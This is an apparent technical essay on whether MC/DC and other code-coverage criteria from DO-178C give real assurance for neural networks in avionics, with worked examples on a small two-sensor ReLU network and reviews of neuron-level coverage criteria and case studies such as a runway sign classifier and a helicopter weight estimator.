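Software can now generate tests that achieve MC/DC, so developers may be tempted to skip the slow work of deriving tests from requirements. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues examined the quality of tests generated this way. They used four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 versions of every system, each with one artificial fault. They generated MC/DC tests with a model checker, a program that searches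 a system's possible behaviour. They then removed redundant tests and compared the remaining sets with random tests of the same total length.

The table gives the median share of faults found when the tester checks only the system's outputs, as testers normally do.

| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
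| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump manager | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests did better than the generated tests on all four avionics systems. They did much worse on the other three systems, where large parts of the program run only after a particular sequence of events that random inputs seldom produce. Even on those three, the generated tests missed more than half of the faults.

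Gay and colleagues attribute the poor results to the test generator. It produced short tests that changed a few inputs and left the rest at zero or false. It also stopped once a condition had affected its own decision, even if later calculations would mask the effect before it reached an output. A stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, requires the effect to reach something the tester checks. On the first cockpit display, tests generated for this criterion found 90.5% of the faults instead of 18.6%. Much of the improvement came from having more tests, since random test suites of the same size found 83.5%.

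The infusion pump also had ten known faults from its actual development. Many were omissions, and coverage cannot reveal missing code. For example, the pump could start with an empty drug reservoir and could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. For the pump manager, only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed on the faulty version when the tester checked the outputs, compared with 27.3% of the random tests.

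Gay and colleagues call their results "quite troublesome" for an industry that gives coverage so much weight. Defenders of coverage reply that it was never meant to be used alone. Chilenski and Miller recommended in 1994 that developers use MC/DC to assess tests written for other reasons, and DO-178C says the same. The experiment gives this reply some support. When Gay and colleagues started from random tests and kept only those that added to MC/DC, the resulting sets found about 1% to 7% more faults on the avionics systems than purely random sets of the same length. This small gain could have been due to chance on one of the four systems.

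Gay and colleagues accept that coverage works better as a supplement, but they doubt that everyone will use it that way. A regulator cannot tell from a report of 100% MC/DC whether the tests came from the requirements or from a generator, so much depends on the tester's honesty. Traceability helps, because each test should lead back to a requirement, but someone could add the links afterwards.

Random tests are also a poor substitute for tests that engineers derive from requirements. Of these experiments, only the one on HETE-2 followed the standard's procedure of testing against the requirements first and then investigating what those tests missed.

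## What happens when the existing rule is applied to a network's code

DO-178C doesn't exempt neural networks, so a developer following it for a Level A network would have to achieve MC/DC on the inference code. This is usually easy but reveals little, and a very small network is enough to show why.

### A network that one test covers

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and the software must raise a flag when their readings, x₁ and x₂, differ by more than 0.5. A network with two neurons between the inputs and the output can do this:

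h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4

The value h₁ is positive when the first sensor reads higher by more than 0.1, and h₂ is positive when the second one does, so they are never both positive. When the readings differ by more than 0.1, y equals the difference minus 0.5, and otherwise it is −0.4. A positive y therefore means that the sensors disagree by more than 0.5.

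A programmer would normally write the inference code with loops, so that the same few lines could run a network of any size:

```
for (j = 0; j < 2; j++) {            // each neuron
    sum = bias[j];
    for (i = 0; i < 2; i++)          // each input
        sum += weight[j][i] * x[i];
    if (sum > 0) h[j] = sum; else h[j] = 0;
}
y = out_bias;
for (j = 0; j < 2; j++)
    y += out_weight[j] * h[j];
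```

The four decisions in this code are the "if" and the three checks for whether a loop should continue. Each has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that it come out true at least once and false at least once.

For the input (1, 0), the first neuron's sum is 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the "if" is true. The second neuron's sum is 0 − 1 − 0.1 = −1.1, so the "if" is false. The output is 0.9 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is correct. Each loop also runs and then stops, so this one test achieves full MC/DC.

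Suppose the weight on h₂ has the wrong sign, so that the network computes h₁ − h₂ − 0.4. For (1, 0), h₂ is zero, so the output is still 0.5 and the test passes. But for (0, 1), the output is −1.3 instead of 0.5. The faulty network misses every disagreement in which the second sensor reads higher.

The surrounding program also compares y with zero, and covering that decision requires a second test in which y is negative. The input (0, 0) meets this requirement, but the correct and faulty networks both output −0.4. These two tests would therefore cover the whole program and still miss the fault.

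An engineer could write the same function by hand in one line:

```
flag = (x1 - x2 > 0.5) || (x2 - x1 > 0.5);
```

This decision has two conditions, and MC/DC requires three tests: one in which only the first condition is true, one in which only the second is true, and one in which neither is. The second test must use an input like (0, 1), which exposes the faulty network. A careful tester would try it anyway, because the requirement covers disagreement in both directions. But if the tester forgot, the coverage report for the handwritten line would reveal the omission, while the report for the network would show 100% coverage without it.

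### Larger networks

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* states that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, present this as a known problem, not as a measured result. The claim is true for statement coverage of code like the loops above, since the computer runs the same lines whatever the input. MC/DC also requires the test to make at least one ReLU neuron positive and leave at least one at zero, which almost any input will do in a network with many neurons.

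*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering a car and detecting malware. One randomly chosen input ran every line of code in most of the networks, and ten inputs did so in all 15. But those ten inputs strongly activated at most a third of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in one. The paper measured coverage by lines of Python, so its results are better evidence about statement coverage than about MC/DC.

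Full code coverage did not show that these networks worked well, since Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in them. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

### Trivial or intractable?

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) write in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* that full MC/DC is trivial for a network that uses tanh and intractable for one that uses ReLU, so it does not give the promised assurance in either case.

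A tanh neuron has no decision to cover because it applies the same smooth formula to every number. The mathematical library that computes tanh may use different formulas for small and large numbers, but those branches have nothing to do with what the network has learned.

The reasoning about ReLU appears in an earlier paper, *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017), which points out that each ReLU neuron contains an if-then-else statement and that the number of possible branchings grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If each of n neurons can be either positive or zero, there are up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. But MC/DC considers each decision separately, so it creates at most two obligations per neuron: some test must make the neuron positive, and some test must leave it at zero. Testing every pattern would be path coverage, a much stricter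 criterion that requires a test for every route through the program.

The difference is enormous even for a small network. The largest network in the 2017 paper had 240 neurons, in four layers of 60.

| Criterion and code | What the tests must do | Obligations for 240 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC, ReLU computed with a "max" instruction | Nothing, as there is no decision | 0 |
| MC/DC, one "if" inside a loop | Make some neuron positive and leave some neuron at zero | 2 |
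| MC/DC, a separate "if" for each neuron | Make every neuron positive at least once and leave it at zero at least once | 480 |
| Path coverage | Produce every possible activation pattern | Up to 2²⁴⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁷² |

One input can meet an obligation for every neuron at once, so 480 obligations may need far fewer than 480 tests. Some obligations may still be difficult or impossible to meet. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the "dying ReLU" problem, in which a neuron's sum is consistently negative, so the neuron stops learning. There may be no input that makes such a neuron's sum positive. This would be a problem for the developer, but a much smaller one than having to test 10⁷² patterns.

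The programs in the first three rows of the table compute the same thing, so a developer can reduce the obligations from 480 to none without changing the network's behaviour. This is an extreme version of the loophole for splitting decisions. In the two-sensor network, a separate "if" for each neuron would require a second test such as (0, 1), which would expose the wrong weight. But the test would do so because the network is tiny and each neuron has a clear role. In a large network, requiring an "if" for each neuron amounts to counting active neurons, and whether that is useful is a separate question.

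The exponential number of patterns does make it hard to prove something about every input. The 2017 paper recommends replacing MC/DC with such proofs, and tries this on networks that suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway. The car should never move sharply left when another vehicle is on its left. Finding the highest leftward speed that a network with four layers of 50 neurons could suggest in this situation took 3.7 hours. With 60 neurons per layer, the search ran out of time, but proving that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second took about three hours.

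Cheng and colleagues trained the networks on the same data, but the highest speed ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 among those for which they could find it. The same looped code could run all of these networks, so a code coverage report would not distinguish the safest from the most dangerous.

### Which premises fail

The rationale for structural coverage was that testers and programmers work from the same requirements, so code that the tests don't exercise indicates a problem that engineers can trace and resolve. With a neural network, testers can still choose inputs from the requirements.

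The premise about programmers does not hold here. Whoever writes the inference code works only from a requirement to multiply, add and apply an activation function, and the same code could read signs or compare sensors.

The third premise, that unexercised code points to a problem, may still be true, but it is no longer useful because a network usually has no unexercised code. Pei and colleagues describe an ordinary program with a bug that appears only for one particular input number. Random tests are very unlikely to include that number, but coverage analysis would show that the branch containing the bug had never run. They compare this with a network that tells faces from cars and mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. The tests may well include no face with a red nose, but they will still run every line of the code, so coverage analysis would not show that anything was missed.

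If the developer writes a separate "if" for each neuron, coverage gaps can appear again, but the last premise fails because nobody can trace them to a cause. A neuron that stays at zero in every test might respond only to a rare kind of sign or do nothing useful. The usual remedies don't help, because the developer has no requirement to base the missing test on, and deleting the neuron could remove behaviour that the aircraft needs.

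In their analysis of Level D, Dmitriev and colleagues also concluded that developers could achieve the structural coverage objectives for a network, but that these objectives were not representative. DO-178C also requires developers to assess how well the tests cover the low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues proposed using the trained model as those requirements, but noted that nobody could then judge whether the tests covered everything in it. They recommended additional work to look for unintended behaviour but did not specify what it should be.

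### Errors in the inference code

One defense of applying MC/DC to inference code is that MC/DC was only meant to check code, and inference code can contain ordinary programming errors. Cheng and colleagues accept that MC/DC can find mistakes such as reading past the end of an array, but they don't consider these the core problem with neural networks.

Such mistakes do occur. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) examined the source code of YOLO, a widely used family of networks that find objects in pictures, with a tool that analyses code without running it. The tool reported several potential faults, including divisions by zero in the training code, and the paper warned that such faults could make the program crash or fail to start. The study did not measure coverage, so it is evidence that the code needs checking, but not that MC/DC is the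 best way to check it.

The program around a network also contains logic that people wrote. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power. A separate function marks the estimate as invalid when the measurements are outside the network's operational design domain. It uses rules of the form "one measurement is below this limit and another is above that limit". An engineer chose each condition for a reason, and MC/DC would show whether the tests had checked that condition's effect.

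The reply is therefore a good reason to keep the existing rule for inference code, as regulators intend to do, but it is not evidence that the weights are right.

### Treating the weights as parameter data

DO-178C defines a parameter data item as a set of data that influences what the software does without changing the executable code, and that developers manage separately. Configuration tables and databases are typical examples. A file of network weights fits this definition well, and classifying it this way would require developers to verify the weights themselves instead of relying on coverage of the code that reads them.

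Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this idea. They argued that the developer would have to verify all the program behaviour that results from the data. They thought this was practical for a small, simple set of parameters but impossible for a large model that people cannot interpret.

Some networks are simple enough to check completely. An engineer can check the two-sensor network on paper. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* deals with networks that compress finite tables, such as the tables of advice in a collision-avoidance system. A developer could compare such a network with its table entry by entry. This isn't possible for a network that processes camera images, because it has no such table.

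Valot and colleagues, who work for Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, adopted the idea anyway for their weight estimator, which they assumed to be Level C. They stored the weights in a separate file and set out their dimensions and permitted ranges in an interface document. Developers can then retrain the network and replace the file without changing the code. They cite two conditions from DO-178C: the code must be robust to the structure and attributes of the data, and the developer's records must allow the data to be managed separately. Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the approach because of a different condition.

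To meet the first condition, they limited the size of the weights by requiring a measure based on the absolute values in each weight matrix to stay below its value before training. They also changed the network's activation functions to keep their outputs between 0 and 1, and calculated the range of every intermediate result to show that none would overflow. When the computer starts, it calculates a checksum of the weights, a number that would almost certainly change if any weight had changed, and compares it with the correct one.

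These safeguards would catch some faults in the two-sensor network but not the one described above. The checksum would reveal a memory error that reversed the sign of the weight after the developer approved the file. But if training produced the wrong sign, the checksum would be calculated from the wrong weight and would match. The size limit would not help either, because reversing a sign leaves the absolute value unchanged.

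Checking the behaviour for every permitted set of weights in advance is not a realistic alternative. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that verification with uncertain weights is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for the simplest networks and arbitrarily small uncertainties. The problem is hard because each unknown weight is multiplied by a value that depends on other unknown weights.

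The evidence that the weight estimator works therefore comes mainly from tests on data the developers did not use for training. On 2,110 samples, the estimator's average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, which met the requirement of less than 3%. Valot and colleagues resampled these results 10,000 times and calculated with 99% confidence that the average error over the whole operational design domain was below 2%. This calculation assumes that the samples are representative of later flights. The bound applies only to the average, so it doesn't rule out large errors in unusual conditions.

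They also checked that the program on the aircraft's computer gave results identical to the trained model's, bit for bit. The results matched in eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. In the ninth, the compiler had combined a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds differently. A stricter compiler setting fixed this. Coverage would not have revealed the discrepancy, because every line ran as intended.

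### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues have worked through the Level D objectives for the runway-sign system and then the additional ones for Level C. For the first study, they trained a version of YOLO on simulated pictures from four American airports in different weather and at different times of day. They tested it on 50 real pictures, many from videos of taxiing aircraft, and on other simulated pictures, some of which showed poor visibility or objects that had writing on them but were not signs. A detection counted as correct if the network identified the type of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than half. Average precision was again above 99%, and the requirement was 95%.

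That figure probably makes the network look slightly better than it is. The network did worse on the test pictures at first, so the team studied its failures, corrected the data and trained it again. The simulated test pictures had therefore influenced development and were no longer a fully independent check.

Level D does not require structural coverage, so the researchers did not have to measure it. They sorted the test pictures into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers confirmed that every requirement had at least one test.

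The version that can brake the aircraft is Level C, which requires statement coverage. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, proposed avoiding the problem by changing the architecture, and Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, implemented the change. They added a second network and a monitor that compares the two. If both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place, the monitor passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. They argue that a wrong answer would then need two separate failures, so each network can be Level D while the system as a whole is Level C.

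This works only if the networks are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the researchers made them as different as they could. The first was the existing YOLO network, written in MATLAB and trained on pictures from the FlightGear simulator. The second used a different design, Faster R-CNN, which first looks for places where a sign might be and then classifies them. A different person developed it in Python, with pictures from the X-Plane simulator.

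The researchers did not measure statement coverage, although one or two pictures would probably have achieved most of it. They considered such a result unrepresentative and used the two-network architecture to justify not meeting the objective. They did the same for the objective of covering the low-level requirements with tests. Of the 23 objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly and justified five through the architecture. The other four concerned tests of the finished program, but the researchers tested only the models.

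The second network is more useful than a coverage report because it would catch many errors that affect only one network, and would catch them during operation, on pictures that no tester had thought of. However, Dmitriev and colleagues did not report how often both networks made the same mistake, and the argument for Level C depends most on that figure. Both networks learned from simulated pictures that met the same data requirements, so a gap in those requirements could affect both. For example, the requirements list distances only from 10 to 16 metres, although the system is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away.

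The monitor is also fairly lenient. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts any result of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can pass when slightly less than half of each overlaps the other. The researchers chose this threshold so that the system would answer more than 95% of the time. A stricter threshold would reject more errors but also leave the pilot without the system more often.

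The version for an aircraft with no pilot, at Level A or B, remains future work. That system could not withhold an answer and rely on a pilot to read the sign.

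## Coverage criteria defined on neurons

Almost any test covers the code that runs a network, so researchers have tried to measure coverage on the trained model instead. Each proposal picks out some items inside the network, such as neurons or pairs of neurons, and gives a rule for when the tests have covered one. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, put this in a general form. If T is the set of tests, U is the set of items and φ is the rule, then:

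coverage(T) = (sum of φ(u, T) over every item u in U) / |U|

The bars mean "the number of". In most criteria, φ is 1 if the tests cover the item and 0 if they don't, so the result is a percentage.

The two-sensor network is small enough to work out each criterion by hand. Its hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, respond when the first or the second sensor reads higher, and a positive output y means that the readings differ by more than 0.5. Three tests are enough for most of what follows:

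| Test | Sum in first neuron | Sum in second neuron | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

ReLU turns the negative sums into zero before they reach the output.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as a counterpart to code coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

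NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

(N is the set of neurons. The published formula has "for all x" instead of "for some x", but the text and the measurements make clear that one test is enough.)

Neuron coverage is most similar to statement coverage in ordinary software, with neurons in place of statements. With a threshold of zero, (1, 0) covers h₁ and (0, 1) covers h₂, so these two tests give the two-sensor network full neuron coverage. Code coverage needed only one test, (1, 0).

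Full neuron coverage shows that every neuron has been active at least once, but not that the activity made any difference to the output. For example, the test (0, 1) exposes the earlier fault in which the weight on h₂ has the wrong sign. The test (0, 0.2) also covers h₂, but it passes despite the fault because the correct network outputs −0.3 and the faulty one −0.5, which are both negative.

The threshold is also a matter of choice. The criterion is easy to satisfy at a threshold of zero, and raising the threshold makes it harder to satisfy without clarifying what a covered neuron has done. For some networks, Pei and colleagues first rescaled the outputs in each layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. In the two-sensor network, this would raise h₁'s output from 0.1 to 1 for the input (0.2, 0), because h₂'s output is even lower.

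### Ranges, boundaries and the strongest neurons

A neuron's role can depend on how strongly it activates, and neuron coverage does not account for this. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore recorded each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data, lowₙ and highₙ. They call the values between these limits the neuron's major function region and the values outside them its corner-case region, and faults can occur in both.

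**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides the range from lowₙ to highₙ into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

This resembles the ordinary practice of dividing an input's range into intervals and testing each one, except that the intervals divide a neuron's output range. If the training data for the two-sensor network contained readings from 0 to 1, each hidden neuron would range from 0 to 0.9. With k = 9, each section would be 0.1 wide. The three tests reach only the lowest and highest sections of each neuron, or 4 of the 18 sections. Reaching all 18 takes at least 16 tests, because h₁ and h₂ are never positive together.

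One input gives each neuron one value, so it can reach at most one section per neuron. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost every test, measured alone, therefore has the same coverage, which makes the criterion useless for ranking individual tests. Ma and colleagues set k, the number of sections per neuron, to 1,000 and 10,000, so full coverage would need at least that many tests.

**Neuron boundary coverage** asks for values outside the training range:

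NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above highₙ + neurons pushed below lowₙ) / (2 × |N|)

**Strong neuron activation coverage** uses only the upper limit:

SNAC(T) = (neurons pushed above highₙ) / |N|

These resemble the tests an engineer would write just beyond a limit in a requirement, but here the limit comes from the training data. In the two-sensor network, h₁ exceeds 0.9 only when the difference between the sensor readings is more than 1, which is impossible if the sensors only produce readings from 0 to 1. A ReLU output can't fall below zero either, so boundary coverage of these two neurons would stay at 0% whatever tests were run. Where inputs can push a neuron past its limits, they may lie outside the operational design domain, where the developer has no requirement for them.

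**Top-k neuron coverage** looks at which neurons in each layer respond most strongly:

TKNC(T, k) = |{n in N : n is among the k highest in its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

With k = 1, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover both hidden neurons. With k = 2, any single test covers both, because the layer has only two neurons. Ma and colleagues also count the different combinations of top neurons across all the layers, which is a little like counting paths through a program. This count has no practical upper limit. On one large image network, 5,000 pictures produced 4,999 different combinations even with k = 1, so the count measured little more than the number of pictures.

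### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

None of these criteria measures whether one neuron affects another, which is the central idea of MC/DC. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to apply that idea to neural networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more, and negative otherwise.

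Two tests x and x′ give **sign-sign coverage** of an earlier neuron i and a later neuron j when:

sign(i, x) ≠ sign(i, x′), sign(j, x) ≠ sign(j, x′), and sign(h, x) = sign(h, x′) for every other neuron h in the same layer as i

Coverage is the share of all such neuron pairs that the tests cover. The definition follows unique-cause MC/DC closely, with signs in place of true and false.

On the two-sensor network, the pairs to cover are h₁ with y and h₂ with y. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover neither pair, since both hidden neurons change sign between them and y stays positive. Adding (0, 0) covers both, because only h₁ and y change sign from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and only h₂ and y change sign from (0, 1) to (0, 0). This makes three tests for two conditions, which matches the usual n + 1 tests for n conditions.

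Sun and colleagues define three more variants, because a neuron's value can change a great deal without changing sign. What counts as a large change is up to the developer. For the later neuron, they required its sum to at least double in the sign-value variant and to grow at least fivefold in the value-value variant, and they acknowledge that these figures are experimental. The last column gives an example for h₁ and y:

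| Variant | Earlier neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Later neuron | Example, with the change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign | (1, 0) and (0, 0): 0.5 to −0.4 |
| Value-sign | Changes value, keeps sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign | (1, 0) and (0.45, 0): 0.5 to −0.05 |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps sign | (0.45, 0) and (0, 0): −0.05 to −0.4 |
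| Value-value | Changes value, keeps sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps sign | (0.45, 0) and (0.2, 0): −0.05 to −0.3 |

Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage. A neuron that changes sign between two tests must be active in one of them.

It is more doubtful that the criterion shows an independent effect. In ordinary MC/DC, a condition that stays true has the same value in both tests, but a neuron that stays positive can go from nearly zero to a very large number. In the example Sun and colleagues use to explain the criterion, the later neuron's sum falls from 0.8 to −14, and the pair counts as covered because one earlier neuron has switched off. Switching that neuron off only lowers the sum to 0, which still counts as positive. The rest of the fall, and therefore the whole change of sign, comes from a neighbour with a weight of −7 that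 rises from 0 to 2. The neighbour counts as unchanged because the criterion treats 0 and 2 as having the same sign.

This weakness is worse in the value-sign and value-value variants, because they let every neuron in the earlier layer change value at once. In another of the paper's examples, a single pair of inputs gives value-value coverage of all three earlier neurons, so it can't show which of them was responsible.

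### A wrong threshold

Suppose the requirement had been to raise the flag when the readings differ by more than 0.3, but the network still uses a threshold of 0.5. The tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all give the right sign. But for (0.4, 0) the output is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the network fails to flag a difference of 0.4.

The three tests had achieved full neuron, top-1 and sign-sign coverage. They had even achieved the equivalent of path coverage by producing every pattern of active and inactive neurons possible in this network, where h₁ and h₂ cannot both be active. The fault is a wrong number, like the 500 typed in place of 5,000 that ordinary MC/DC could miss. Ordinary software can have many other kinds of fault, but training a network produces only numbers.

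Criteria based on values do better here. Value-sign coverage requires a test in which the readings differ by between 0.1 and 0.5, and tests in about half of that interval expose the fault. Sign-value coverage, with the doubling rule, requires a difference between 0.3 and 0.5, which is exactly where the network is wrong. Nine-section coverage also requires tests in that range.

The success of the sign-value variant is a coincidence. If the requirement had been 0.7, the network would wrongly flag a difference of 0.6. Tests with differences of 1, 0.45 and 0.2 in each direction, plus (0, 0), satisfy all four variants, and the network gets all seven right. Nine-section coverage would still find the fault, but only because each hidden neuron happens to compute the difference between the readings. The requirement is defined on that same quantity, so dividing up the neuron's range also divides up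 the requirement. Testers can't count on the neurons in a network that reads runway signs to compute the quantities in its requirements.

### How the number of pairs grows

If layer k has sₖ neurons, the number of pairs between neighbouring layers is:

s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + s₍K₋₁₎s_K

Doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of neurons but quadruples the number of pairs. The motorway network has four hidden layers of 60 neurons, which gives 240 items for neuron coverage and 10,800 pairs between neighbouring hidden layers. With 120 neurons per layer, it would have 480 neurons and 43,200 pairs. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs between them.

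This problem seldom arises with ordinary MC/DC, because most decisions in avionics code have a single condition. A neuron in a fully connected layer, by contrast, has as many conditions as there are neurons in the previous layer.

Papers differ on which pairs to count. Sun and colleagues include those between the last hidden layer and the output. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on test generation, counts only pairs of hidden neurons. Under that rule, the two-sensor network has no pairs to cover.

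One way to reduce the number of pairs is to keep only the ten earlier neurons with the largest weights for each later neuron. This cuts the 10,800 pairs to 1,800, and the total then grows in proportion to the width. Sun and colleagues found that this gave similar coverage on small networks. For a large image network, they grouped neurons into sets and sampled 2,000 pairs of sets. Both methods are sensible, but "full coverage" then refers only to the selected pairs. For language models, Ren and colleagues considered only criteria whose computation grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network.

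### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how much a test input x differs from the training data in the network's internal representation. They record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list, α(x), called the activation trace, and offer two ways to compare it with the traces of the training examples.

Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

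LSA(x) = −log f(x), where f(x) = (1/m) × (sum of K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) over the m training examples xᵢ)

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two traces are the same. An input far from all the training examples has a low density f and therefore a high surprise.

Distance-based surprise is for networks that sort inputs into classes:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

Here a is the nearest training example that the network puts in the same class as x, and b is the nearest example to a in any other class. The double bars mean distance.

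Suppose the two-sensor network had been trained on only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The input (0.4, 0) has the trace (0.3, 0), and the network classifies it as agreement. The nearest training example in that class is (0, 0), at a distance of 0.3. The nearest example to (0, 0) in the other class is 0.9 away, so the surprise is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

Surprise coverage divides the scale from 0 up to a chosen limit into n equal intervals:

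SC(T) = (intervals that contain the surprise of at least one test) / n

A test set with high coverage includes inputs ranging from very similar to the training data to very unfamiliar. The three original tests would cover none of the intervals, because each repeats a training example and so has a surprise of exactly zero, just below the first interval. A tester looking for moderately surprising inputs might well try (0.4, 0) and discover that the threshold is wrong.

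But surprise measures only how unfamiliar an input is, and a network can be wrong about familiar inputs. If the developers had misread the requirement and labelled (0.4, 0) as agreement in the training data, the surprise of that test would be zero and the network would still be wrong.

Kim and colleagues say that surprise coverage isn't structural coverage in the usual sense. A program has a finite number of branches, but an input can be arbitrarily surprising, so someone has to choose an upper limit on surprise. If the limit is too high, the tester has to find irrelevant inputs, such as a traffic sign for a network that classifies animals.

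### Generating tests to raise coverage

Testers can write a test for a missed branch by reading its condition. Working out a test from a neuron's weights is much harder, so most work on neuron coverage relies on automatic search. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and describes the usual loop. A program slightly changes existing inputs, measures the coverage, and uses the result to choose what to change next, until it reaches a target or runs out of time.

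Gradient search uses the same mathematics as training, but it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. To activate h₂ starting from (1, 0), the program works out that its sum, x₂ − x₁ − 0.1, rises when x₂ goes up and x₁ goes down. With steps of 0.3, the input moves to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (0.4, 0.6), where the sum is 0.1 and the neuron is active. (The search has to follow the sum and not the ReLU output, which stays at zero and gives no direction.)

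Pei and colleagues combined this with a search for errors. Their program takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree, with c as the agreed class. It picks one network, j, and an inactive neuron, n, then changes the input to increase:

(sum of the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (network j's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (output of n)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. If the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the program saves the input as a test. Limiting the changes, for example to making a picture lighter or darker, keeps the inputs fairly realistic.

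According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Ma and colleagues used existing methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network changes its answer, and showed that these examples raised coverage. They did not develop a method to search for inputs that meet their own criteria.

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") is more exact. The program runs the network on the existing tests and finds the one that comes closest to meeting an unmet obligation. It then fixes which neurons should be active. This determines whether each ReLU passes its sum through or outputs zero, so the network becomes a set of linear equations. Linear programming then finds the input closest to the chosen test that satisfies them.

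For example, to cover h₁ and y starting from (0, 0), the program must find an input that makes h₁ active, h₂ inactive and y at least zero. If readings cannot be negative, the closest solution is (0.5, 0). This point is on the network's own threshold, which is a good place for a test. If the required threshold were 0.7, a test just above this point would expose the fault, but if it were 0.3, the same test would pass despite the fault.

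On one digit-recognition network with 378 hidden neurons, each calculation took Sun and colleagues between about half a second and one second. At those speeds, trying each of the 22,852 pairs of hidden neurons once would take about four and a half hours. For larger networks, they switched to a gradient search.

All of these methods produce inputs without a known right answer. Pei and colleagues look for disagreement between networks, which misses any mistake the networks share. Sun and colleagues compare each new input with a similar one whose label they know, and count a different answer as an error. This is reasonable for pictures, since changing a few pixels slightly shouldn't turn a stop sign into something else. It works badly for the two-sensor network. With a requirement of 0.5, the network should give different answers for differences of 0.49 and 0.51, but the check would report an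 error. With a requirement of 0.3, the network should give different answers for 0.29 and 0.31 but doesn't, and the check would pass it.

### Can anyone trace the gap?

An uncovered branch is useful because an engineer can trace it to a cause, as the testers did with the solar paddles on HETE-2.

This can work for neurons too, if they have known roles. In the two-sensor network with the wrong sign on h₂, no tests can give sign-sign coverage of h₂ and y, because h₂ can only push y further below zero. The missing coverage would lead an engineer who knows that h₂ is supposed to raise the flag to check its weight and find the mistake.

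In larger networks, a neuron's role is usually unknown. Pei and colleagues label neurons "nose" and "red" to illustrate their idea, but add that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular feature. Some neurons in the fully connected layers were very hard to activate, so they excluded those layers and reported the time taken to reach 100% coverage on the rest. This was harmless in a comparison of search methods, but a developer working to DO-178C would have to explain every hard-to-activate neuron.

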